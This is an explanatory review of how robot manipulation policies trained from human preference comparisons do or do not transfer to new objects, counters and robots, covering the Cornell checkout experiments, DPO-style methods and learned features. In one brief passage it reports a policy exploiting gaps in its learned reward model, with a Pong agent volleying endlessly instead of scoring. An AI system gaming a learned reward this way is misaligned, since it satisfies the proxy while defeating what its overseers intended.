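# Transfer of preference-learned robot manipulation policies to new objects and environments

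## What does a robot learn from preferences, and what could transfer?

Preference learning is a way of teaching a robot arm how to move by showing a person two motions and asking which is better. It suits jobs that an arm can do in many ways, some of which people like much more than others. Suppose an arm at a grocery checkout has learned from such comparisons to carry a knife past a shopper at a safe distance. The shop then moves the arm to another counter, where it has to bag a pair of scissors. The arm may well get the scissors into the bag, but whether it keeps them clear of the next shopper depends on what the comparisons taught it. It may have learned to keep sharp things away from people, or only to swing wide on one side of the first counter. Both rules fit every comparison from that counter, and they lead to different motions only when something changes, such as the object or the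 counter.

The knife example comes from *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016). That paper continued the checkout experiments that Jain, Wojcik and colleagues began at Cornell University in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013).

A trajectory is the sequence of observations and movements in one attempt at a task. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers often start by training a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. Good demonstrations are hard to give with an arm that has many joints. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating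 Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people steered a Fetch robot's arm from a keyboard, and many of them struggled. A demonstration also shows what the person managed to do, which can differ from what they want the robot to do.

A preference label is less demanding for people to give. It records which of two trajectories a judge preferred, where the judge is either a person or a program standing in for one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, also lets the judge call a tie or discard a pair in which neither trajectory shows the desired behaviour. Its judges are programs that consult a known reward, because collecting human answers would be too slow for comparing many algorithms. Earlier studies had used programs that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues added human failings, such as random mistakes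 and a bias towards the end of a clip, and found that algorithms that did well on correct labels often did poorly once some labels were wrong.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is a learned function that scores trajectories so that preferred ones score higher. The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one trajectory. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of trajectories A and B, then

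$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training starts from the labels that people gave and adjusts the reward model to make them as probable as possible.

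The labels therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general version for language models, which is that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For a robot, the scene corresponds to the prompt. If people only compare trajectories within the same scene, their labels don't determine whether the best motion at a crowded counter is better or worse than a mediocre one at an empty counter.

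Safety constraints are limits that the robot must respect whatever its task, such as a minimum distance from people. A constraint needs a threshold, but preference comparisons only give an ordering. Someone who prefers 60 centimetres of clearance to 20 may find 60 ample, or may want a full metre but have seen no trajectory that offered it, and the label would be the same in either case.

The labels also don't fully determine the size of the differences between scores. Lee and colleagues multiply the scores by a "rationality constant". When the constant is zero, the judge picks at random, and as it grows, the judge comes closer to always picking the higher score. A careful judge with mild preferences can therefore produce the same pattern of labels as a careless judge with strong ones.

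### Two routes to a policy

The older approach is to learn a reward model and then optimise a policy against it. Christiano and colleagues made this work with neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. The policy attempts a task in simulation, a program picks pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model learns from these choices while reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

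The same study shows an early example of a problem that matters for transfer. When the researchers collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the intended goal, and the policy exploited what the model missed. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. As the policy changed, it reached situations that no label covered. Christiano and colleagues scored their simulated robots in the environments where they had trained, so the study provides little evidence about new environments. However, one agent that had learned to keep level with other cars in a racing game faltered when the background changed.

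A robot can optimise against a reward model without reinforcement learning. The Cornell arm, for example, used a motion planner to propose paths and took the one with the highest learned score.

The newer route adjusts the policy directly from preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues worked it out for language models. They begin with the usual aim of the first route, which is to raise the reward without straying too far from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before tuning. A number β sets how strongly the training penalises straying. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy under that aim is

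$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. It cancels. What remains is a loss on each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

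$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the same curve that turned a difference of 1 into 73%. Suppose tuning doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. With β at 1, the tuned policy implies an 80% chance that a judge would choose the preferred response. With β at 0.5, it implies only 67%, so the policy has to move further from its starting point to fit the same labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to simpler code and steadier training.

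In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained policies for simulated robot manipulation directly on preferences. Suppose a robot arm fails to reach its goal in two clips, but moves towards it in the first and away from it in the second. If the only reward is for arriving, both clips earn zero, yet people prefer the first. Hejna and colleagues conclude that people judge by regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. The labels would then reflect what reinforcement learning calls the advantage function. They therefore score a stretch of behaviour by summing the log-probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Their method matched earlier approaches built on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast, and with denser labels it beat them on five of six tasks. GRAPE, a later method for VLAs, applies a loss from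 the same family to whole robot trajectories.

### What each route carries into a new setting

In the training environment, the two routes have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also that their loss can represent every set of preferences the Bradley–Terry model can. They leave open how a directly tuned policy generalises compared with one trained on an explicit reward model. In a new setting, engineers can optimise or plan against a reward model again, taking the new counter and shopper into account, whereas they can only run a tuned policy as it is and hope its behaviour is still suitable.

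Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared reusing a learned reward with reusing a policy in simulation. They trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy, trained for the damaged body on the learned reward, turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3. The old policy, reused unchanged, did not move forward and scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward achieved about two fifths of that score. *OPIRL* (2021) reports the same pattern with other changes to an ant's body and surroundings, where reused policies failed to advance although they had been near-optimal in the original environment.

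These are legged robots, and their rewards came from demonstrations, so the numbers do not carry over to arms that learn from preferences. The method used by Fu and colleagues also transferred only when they restricted the reward to depend on where the robot is, not on which action it takes. A reward that depends on actions can encode the layout of the training environment. In a maze with the gap on the left, for example, going left gets a high reward, and it still does after the gap moves to the right. The advantage function is this kind of reward, since it rates each action against the best one in the training environment. If Hejna and colleagues are right that people label by regret, a reward model fitted to human preferences may also depend on the training environment in this way.

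Palan and colleagues ran a closer test on a real arm. They learned each user's reward in one layout, optimised a policy for it in simulation, and ran the policy in layouts with the obstacle elsewhere. Rewards learned from demonstrations alone often put too much weight on avoiding collisions. In a layout where the obstacle stood nearer to the robot, the arm did not reach for the goal, because the penalty for going near the obstacle outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Rewards learned from one demonstration and 15 preference queries had this problem much less, and users judged that robot better at the task. Optimising again in a new layout will reproduce any errors in the reward.

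The engineers also need a simulator, a planner or many fresh attempts on the real robot. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) judge that the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm needs too many attempts for real arms. They instead use a learned reward model to train a policy on recorded trajectories, and they run that policy at test time. A study can therefore take the first route in training and still deploy a fixed policy, in which case the reward model doesn't help at the new counter.

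### Kinds of change

"New" covers several things, and results for one do not stand in for another.

| Change | What differs from training | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| New object, same category | Colour, size or shape of the item | A longer knife |
| New object, other category | The item, its name and how it handles | Scissors |
| New environment | Lighting, background, clutter, position of people | Another counter |
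| Both | Object and environment together | Scissors at another counter |
| New task | What the robot has to achieve | Handing the knife to the shopper |
| New robot | The arm, gripper or hand | An arm with a longer reach |

A held-out test uses objects, environments or tasks that the researchers kept out of training. Its difficulty depends on what they count as new. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) counts an object as new if it is in the same category as the training objects but differs in attributes such as colour, size or geometry. Scissors would therefore fall outside the test for an arm trained on knives. The study also tests new objects and new environments together, a combination that Jain and colleagues found harder than either alone.

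*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change as visual if it alters the starting images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Dimming the light is only a visual change, but replacing a carrot with a courgette is all three. In the paper's tests, open vision-language-action models often struggled with semantic changes, despite pre-training on internet-scale language data.

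Whether a change is visual or behavioural can depend on the preferences a robot should follow. A shopper standing beside the counter, out of the arm's way, is a visual change if the robot only has to bag scissors, but a behavioural one if it should also keep blades away from people, because the correct path changes. Following the preference can therefore be hard in a test where completing the task is easy.

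### Completing the task and completing it in the preferred way

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, regardless of how it does so. An arm that bags the scissors in nine attempts out of ten has a success rate of 90%, whether it kept clear of the shopper in all nine or in none. An arm can also move as people prefer but fail the task, as Palan and colleagues' arm did when it stayed well away from the obstacle and never reached the goal. They asked their users to rate separately whether the robot "accomplished the task well" and whether it "did what I wanted".

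In Torne and colleagues' table-setting experiment on a real arm, policies trained only on success or failure learned to put the items in the right places, but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. More detailed scoring does not by itself capture how people want a task done. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* replaces the success rate with a score of up to three points for each step of a task. This separates good policies from mediocre ones, but a preference affects the score only if someone has written it into the criteria.

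Preference labels can also mix success with manner. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, the robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula. One trajectory may deliver the toast with the gripper's fingers, and another may use the spatula but drop the toast. A person choosing the better one overall must weigh success against manner, and the label does not record that weighting. Torne and colleagues instead let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the trajectories on each. Across four tasks on a real arm, the resulting policies beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points.

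## How well did the first learned preferences carry over to new objects and rooms?

The Cornell experiments left success to a motion planner, which searched for collision-free paths from start to goal. Jain and colleagues judged only how the arm moved once it held the item, so people's feedback concerned things like how near a knife came to a shopper or whether a carton of eggs stayed upright. The experiments give no evidence on whether the arm could pick up unfamiliar objects.

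The group used Baxter, an assembly-line robot, to check out groceries and PR2, a research robot, to do household chores such as pouring water. They began with PR2 but published the checkout results first. *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*, by Jain, Sharma and Saxena, then added the household tasks, and a later journal paper combined the two.

### Learning from small corrections

The robots learned by coactive learning, in which the user improves on the system's proposal without having to supply the best answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* with search engines and film recommendations in mind. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the user would probably have preferred a list with B and D at the top. The system can learn from that preference even if a still better list exists.

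On the robot, the method runs in a loop. The planner samples a set of trajectories for the task, and the robot ranks them by its current scores. The user watches the proposals in a simulator, because early ones can be motions nobody would want near people. The user then accepts the top trajectory or returns a better one, and the robot adjusts its scores before the next round. The planner by itself returned many near-identical paths, so the researchers added artificial obstacles to vary them, since the robot can only choose among the paths it has sampled.

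Users could improve a trajectory in three ways. In re-ranking, they went down the robot's ranked list and clicked on the first trajectory that was better than the top one. On Baxter, they could also hold the robot's wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and push one point of the path to a better place. Jain and colleagues call this zero-G feedback. It helps when every trajectory on the list is bad, because re-ranking can only select from that list. PR2 has no such mode, so its users dragged the point on a screen.

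Each correction works as a preference label in which the trajectory that the user picked or made beats the robot's.

### Scoring by attributes

The robot scores a trajectory y in a scene x with a weighted sum:

$$s(x,y) = w_O \cdot \phi_O(x,y) + w_E \cdot \phi_E(x,y)$$

The features φ are numbers that the researchers chose to describe a motion, and the robot learns the weights w. The first term covers how the carried item passes other objects, and the second covers everything else about the motion.

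The first term lets a preference carry over to an unfamiliar object. Jain and colleagues described each object by yes-or-no attributes, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop, for example, is fragile and electronic, while a glass table is only fragile. Wherever the path comes close to another object or passes above it, the robot records four numbers. Three are distances to collision along the three axes, and the fourth indicates whether the object lies directly below. The robot learns four weights for each pairing of an attribute of the carried item with an attribute of the other object. With these six attributes, there are 36 pairings and therefore 144 weights.

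Suppose people correct the arm when it carries a bowl of water over a laptop. Their corrections change the weights that pair liquid with electronic and liquid with fragile. The same weights apply when the arm later carries a bottle of juice past a phone, even though it has handled neither object before.

The drawback is that the first term treats objects with the same attributes alike. Knives and scissors both count as sharp, so the arm cannot learn to leave more room around one than the other.

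The second term has 75 features, of which 27 describe the arm's posture, 28 describe the carried item's tilt and wobble, and 20 describe the item's distance from surfaces and the goal. None of them depends on attributes, so a weight on keeping the item upright applies equally to a cup of coffee and a box of cornflakes, even though tilting the cornflakes doesn't matter.

### One correction in numbers

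After each correction, the robot adds the features of the user's trajectory to its weights and subtracts the features of its own:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \phi(\text{user's trajectory}) - \phi(\text{robot's trajectory})$$

A toy score has two features, a sharp item's distance from the nearest person and the path's height above the counter, both in metres. Both weights start at zero. The robot proposes carrying a knife 0.2 m from the shopper at a height of 0.5 m. The user moves the path to 0.6 m away at a height of 0.4 m. The new weights are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for distance and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for height. The robot's path now scores 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the user's path scores 0.20.

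Now the arm has to bag scissors at another counter. One path passes 0.3 m from the shopper at a height of 0.3 m and scores 0.09. Another passes 0.7 m away at a height of 0.6 m and scores 0.22, so the arm takes the second path. It has had no feedback about scissors or that counter.

The example also shows how an accidental difference in a correction can affect the weights. The user's path happened to be 10 centimetres lower, so the weights now slightly penalize height, which the user may never have intended. Later corrections can remove this penalty, but a single correction is not enough to distinguish the change the user wanted from the others that came with it.

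The weights also determine how much height can offset distance. With 0.4 on distance and −0.1 on height, a path that passes 10 centimetres closer to the shopper scores just as well if it is 40 centimetres lower. Jain and colleagues write that a knife should "strictly" stay at a safe distance from people. A weighted sum expresses a preference for distance but doesn't enforce it as a safety constraint, because a large enough gain on another feature can always offset a closer pass.

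### What the guarantee covers

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a limit on how far the system's proposals fall short of the best ones, and Jain and colleagues adapted the proof to trajectories. Let s* be the user's own score, which the robot never sees. The regret in one round is the gap in s* between the best trajectory and the one the robot proposed. Over T rounds,

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2C\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

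Here w* is the vector of weights behind the user's score, ‖w*‖ is its length, and C is the greatest length that a trajectory's feature vector can have. α is the share of the gap that a correction closes. If α is 0.5, the user's trajectory recovers at least half of what the robot's proposal lacked. The term ξ_t covers the shortfall in rounds where the correction closes less than that share. If users always close their share of the gap, the second part of the bound is zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

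The proof compares the dot product of the robot's weights and w* with the length of the robot's weights. In each round, the dot product grows by exactly the amount the user improved the trajectory. The squared length grows by at most 4C² per correction, because the robot's proposal had the top score before the correction, so after T rounds the length is at most 2C√T. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2C√T‖w*‖. Apart from the ξ terms, the total regret is at most 1/α times that, and dividing by T gives the bound. The proof assumes that the robot's proposal outscores the user's trajectory under the old weights. This holds for re-ranking, but it may fail for a path that the user shaped by hand and the planner never sampled.

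The theorem also assumes that the user's score is a weighted sum of exactly the features the researchers chose. If people care about something outside those features, the robot can't learn it from any number of corrections. Corrections must also improve the trajectory on average. In the public reviews of their 2013 paper, a referee asked Jain and colleagues what happens when a user returns a worse trajectory, and they replied that only the average matters. Shivaswamy and Joachims had checked this assumption on web searches by 16 students. The ranking they inferred from a student's clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

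The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, including those with new objects and new counters, but it averages over rounds in which the user keeps making corrections. It therefore does not limit how bad the first proposal at a new counter can be. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can do better in general. In their example, each situation has a feature that none of the earlier ones had, so nothing the system has learned applies and it gets every situation wrong. Whether a preference carries over therefore depends on how similar the new scene is to the old ones in the chosen features, and only experiments can determine this.

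### Testing a new object, a new environment, or both

Jain and colleagues used 16 checkout tasks and 35 household tasks. In each task, the objects, the environment or both differed between training and testing. They might replace a bowl with a cup, or an egg carton with tomatoes. To change the environment, they might rearrange the objects or use a different starting point, which are smaller changes than moving to another shop.

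The tasks fell into three types. The first depended mainly on the item itself, such as a flower vase that should stay upright. The second involved the surroundings, as when the arm moved water near a laptop. The third put a person near a knife, hot coffee or a bowl of water.

Experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. One expert rated all the checkout trajectories, according to the 2013 paper by Jain and colleagues. The researchers did not give these ratings to the coactive method, but used them to measure how well it ranked trajectories.

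Their measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It adds up the ratings of the top k trajectories, giving less weight to lower places, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{l_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{best possible DCG@}k}$$

where l_i is the rating of the trajectory in place i. Suppose five trajectories have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the robot's top three are those rated 3, 5 and 1. The sum is 3 + 5/1.585 + 1/2 = 6.65. The best order gives 5 + 4/1.585 + 3/2 = 9.02, so nDCG@3 is 0.74. For nDCG@1 only the top trajectory counts, and the result is 3/5, or 0.6. That version suits a robot that simply runs its first choice, while nDCG@3 suits one whose user picks from a short list.

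nDCG@1 compares the robot's choice with the best trajectory in the sample. If the planner's best trajectory is rated only 2, a robot that ranks it first still gets a perfect score of 1.0. When the best trajectory is rated 5, the lowest possible score is 0.2, because the rating scale starts at 1.

### What pre-training was worth

The main comparison was between a robot that had already received feedback on similar tasks and one that learned each new task from scratch. The pre-trained robot started with better rankings in all three cases: a new object, a new environment, and both together. Changing both was hardest. Both robots improved over 20 rounds of feedback, and the pre-trained robot's lead disappeared. Jain and colleagues describe the final results as "(almost) identical" in the 2013 paper.

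Pre-training therefore saved some corrections but did not improve the final result. The value of that saving depends on what happens in the early rounds. A bad first proposal in a simulator wastes a few minutes of the user's time, but when an arm carries out its first choice beside a shopper, the ranking before any feedback matters most.

Jain and colleagues also trained a ranker directly on the experts' large set of ratings from other tasks, and treated it as an upper bound on how well any method could generalise to new tasks. Before any feedback on the new task, it ranked trajectories better than every other method, but coactive learning overtook it after about five corrections. The ranker stayed fixed on the new tasks because updating it would have required experts to rate trajectories there too.

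The researchers also compared coactive learning with three methods that did not use expert ratings. One planned a path without considering preferences, and another followed preferences the researchers had written by hand. The third, maximum-margin planning, treats each correction as an ideal demonstration, so it gathers contradictory examples. The table gives nDCG@1 averaged over 20 rounds, with both learning methods starting each task untrained.

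| Method | Checkout, all tasks | Checkout, near people | Household, all tasks | Household, near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The hand-written preferences worked fairly well at the checkout when the surroundings mattered, as with a carton of eggs, scoring 0.77. Near people, they hardly improved on a planner without preferences. Jain and colleagues note that some preferences, such as not moving heavy things over fragile ones, are hard to specify by hand.

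The average of 0.90 for checkout tasks near people is high, but averages are a weak measure of safety. An arm that is always slightly too close could get the same score as one that is usually fine and occasionally dangerous. For example, when the best available trajectory has a rating of 5, seven passes with the top rating and one with the lowest also average 0.90.

### Teaching the robot in person

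In a small user study, five people trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, and two trained PR2 on household tasks. They gave feedback on each task until the robot's first choice satisfied them. On Baxter this took an average of 5.5 minutes per task, with three re-rankings and two zero-G corrections, in which the person moved the arm by hand. People relied more on these hand corrections as tasks became harder. In one household example, the robot at first planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, and after six rounds of feedback it went around them.

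The study measured how quickly people can teach a task, not how well one task prepares the robot for the next, so it adds little on new objects or rooms. It does bear on transfer between people, because the users also rated trajectories that others had taught. On Baxter, users' ratings of their own trajectories differed from their ratings of other people's by an average of 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Jain and colleagues conclude that preferences varied only marginally. Individual users differed, however. One rated their own results 4.4 and the others' 3.2, while another rated their own 3.0 and the others' 3.7. Two of the five also gave low marks to the ranker trained on expert ratings, which the researchers attribute to a possible mismatch between the expert's preferences and the users'. With five users, this is only weak evidence that a preference learned from one person may not suit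 another.

### Did the preference about people carry over?

The results don't show whether the arm kept blades away from people after a change of object or counter. Only the three-way test measures transfer, and its curves average over all three types of task. The separate scores for tasks near people come from robots that learned each task without pre-training. If pre-training had raised the starting score by 0.15 on the other two types of task and not at all on tasks near people, the average would still have risen by 0.10, just as it would with a gain of 0.10 on all three.

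It is also unclear how much the attributes contributed. In the 2013 paper, Jain and colleagues tested each group of features alone on the checkout tasks:

| Features | All tasks | Near people |
|---|---|---|
| How the item passes other objects, by attribute | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Posture of the arm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tilt and wobble of the item | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Distance from surfaces and goal | 0.75 | 0.81 |
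| All features together | 0.89 | 0.90 |

These are again nDCG@1 scores for robots that started each task from scratch. The tilt and wobble features did better alone than the attribute features, even though they contain no information about what is sharp or fragile. Within a single task the knife is always sharp, so the robot can manage without that attribute. Attributes should matter most when the robot moves from one object to another, but the researchers did not report this comparison for pre-trained robots. The experiment therefore shows that the whole set of features transferred to some extent, but not that the attributes were the reason.

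The robot also did not have to recognise anything, because Jain and colleagues gave it complete knowledge of the scene, including the position and attributes of each object. They suggested that a labelling program could supply these in practice. If such a program fails to mark a pair of scissors as sharp, none of the weights for sharp items apply, and the arm may carry the scissors like a harmless object, however well it learned from the knife. The test therefore does not cover the step from camera images to a correct description. Later methods try to learn such descriptions instead of relying on labels made by hand.

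Referees raised some of these points in the public reviews of the paper by Jain and colleagues. The reviews include objections to the assumption of perfect knowledge and to the amount of manual work in the features. One referee doubted that the features would suit other robots. The researchers replied that they had since moved from PR2 to Baxter with the same algorithm and features. However, they trained Baxter afresh, so the features used to describe a motion carried over to the new robot, but the learned weights did not.

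### PlanIt and the move to more rooms

Correcting a robot task by task is slow, which limited how many scenes the Cornell group could cover. In a follow-up, *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) collected feedback over the internet instead. They used photographs to rebuild 122 bedrooms and living rooms in a simulator and added people watching television, talking or working. Users watched 2,500 short videos of a PR2 robot driving through these rooms and marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad.

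For each of six human activities, the model learns a cost that reflects which places a robot should avoid, measured relative to the person and the object they are using. When someone is watching television, the cost reflects how bad it is to cross at each point between the viewer and the screen, with each point expressed as a fraction of the distance between them. The same cost therefore applies whether the sofa is two metres from the screen or four. Attributes helped the checkout arm in a similar way, by describing a new scene in terms that old scenes shared.

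Users did not say which activity the robot had disturbed. In a bad stretch of video, the robot might block one person's view and also pass close behind another who is working. The learning procedure therefore alternates between estimating which activity each bad point most likely disturbed and adjusting the cost for each activity to fit those estimates.

The tests used rooms that the model had not seen. In one version, the new rooms were the same type as the training rooms, either bedrooms or living rooms. In the other, the model trained on one type and was tested on the other. The error rate below is the chance that a method ranks a worse trajectory above a better one.

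| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 52% | 48% |
| Staying as far as possible from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Counting interruptions by hand-written rules | 30% | 23% |
| Coactive learning, as in the 2013 paper | 33% | 34% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 27% | 17% |

Training on one type of room and testing on another did not measurably increase errors. Error rates were lower after training on the other type, but with standard errors of three to five points, the differences could be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that living rooms are easier to learn from because they contain fewer activities at once, about two on average compared with three in bedrooms. That could explain the lower error rate in bedrooms, but not why training on bedrooms worked at least as well for living rooms as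 training on living rooms did.

PlanIt's advantage over other methods is clear only in living rooms. In bedrooms, the version trained on bedrooms did about as well as coactive learning and slightly worse than the hand-written rules. Coactive learning also trained on fewer environments, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the method. PlanIt's error rate fell as more users gave feedback, which supports the researchers' case for collecting feedback on a large scale.

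These numbers are indirect evidence about arms, because they describe a robot driving across a floor, where a trajectory is a line on a map, and the simulator gave the model everyone's location and activity. Jain and colleagues also tried the approach on an arm holding a knife near a person and a laptop. Users labelled videos in the same way, and the resulting map penalised positions near the face and blades pointing towards the person most heavily, as most people would want. However, the paper shows the map for only one room and gives no error rate for the knife in that room or any other.

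## What lets a preference apply to an object, task or robot it was not taught on?

A learned preference can apply to a new case only through something the new case shares with the old ones. A rule such as swinging wide on one side of the first checkout counter depends on a position, which may be wrong when the next shopper stands elsewhere.

The distance to the nearest person, by contrast, means the same thing at any counter. Jain and colleagues supplied inputs of this kind by hand, with attributes such as "sharp". In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that robots should learn such inputs from people. A robot's representation (its internal description of a scene) can be good enough for carrying a mug and still leave out what people care about in how the robot carries it.

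### Teaching the robot a missing feature

A robot can start to learn such a description from a correction that its existing features can't account for. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an arm that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes the arm aside. If the robot's features cover only the cup's tilt and its height above the table, no weighting of them explains the push.

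In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the same work, the robot detects this by comparing the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the real push took much more effort, the person probably had something else in mind, and the robot asks for help.

The person answers with feature traces. For the laptop, they place the gripper above it, where the missing feature is strongest, and move the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes the feature weakens along the way, so every earlier state in the trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. Each pair of states works like a preference label, and a small neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula.

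A few traces produce a lot of data. The average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. The method also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value, so it counts each pair of starts and each pair of ends as a tie. Ten average traces therefore give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

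An expert taught six features to a real seven-joint Jaco arm, including whether a cup is upright and how close the gripper is to a person, with positions in front of the person counting more than positions at their side. The researchers compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. For a version where the laptop was in a different place during the test, they collected 40 traces instead of the usual 20. One likely difficulty is that traces recorded with the laptop always in one spot fit distance from the laptop and distance from that spot on the table equally well.

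Bobu and colleagues then gave the robot some features and left one for it to learn. In one of the three tasks, the missing feature was closeness to a person. They compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The rewards built on taught features came closer to the intended reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more recorded states. Motions planned with these rewards also scored better across 100 random pairs of start and goal. As in the Cornell experiments, a planner handled reaching the goal.

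Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and rewards built on them still outperformed rewards learned from demonstrations. In the longer version of the work, where people could teach every feature from scratch before teaching the reward, this advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

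The traces came from people, so this is stronger evidence than a test with simulated answers. However, the tests changed the arm's position and the laptop's location, never the type of object. The network takes the laptop's position from fixed places in its input, so the feature would apply to a phone only if someone entered the phone's position there. The person must also know which feature is missing and be able to show it. Bobu and colleagues suspect that comfort is too abstract to teach this way, and that traces are cumbersome for features that change abruptly, such as constraints. It may be easier to name a criterion in words, as Torne and colleagues let people do in 2026.

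### Asking which motions are alike

People cannot always break down what they care about into features they could teach one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. The person may judge two motions similar, even if they look different, because both stay low over the table and far from the laptop.

A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar trajectories closer together in this description. For a trajectory A, a similar one P and the odd one out N, the loss is

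$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

where d is the squared distance between two descriptions and α is a margin. The person has not said which of the two similar trajectories should serve as A, so the method adds up the loss for both choices.

Suppose the description is a single number, α is 0.1, and the network places the two similar trajectories at 0.2 and 0.5 and the odd one at 0.9. With the trajectory at 0.2 as the reference, the loss is zero, because 0.09 − 0.49 + 0.1 is negative. With the trajectory at 0.5 as the reference, the loss is 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.03, so training will move that trajectory closer to its partner or further from the odd one. After training on many such answers, the robot freezes the description and learns each person's reward as a function of it from ordinary preference labels.

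Preference labels could in principle teach the description too, but they reflect what one person wants on one occasion. If someone cares only about keeping coffee off the laptop, their labels give no information about height above the table, which may matter to the next user. Questions about similarity do not depend on a particular preference in this way.

In simulation, a program answered the similarity questions using four features, including the gripper's distance from a person. Reward models built on a description learned from 1,000 of these questions predicted 20 new preferences better than those built on any alternative. With only 100 questions, the method did not help on the simulated arm. Descriptions learned from earlier preference labels often did worse than a random, untrained network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those descriptions had captured features that merely correlated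 with the labels.

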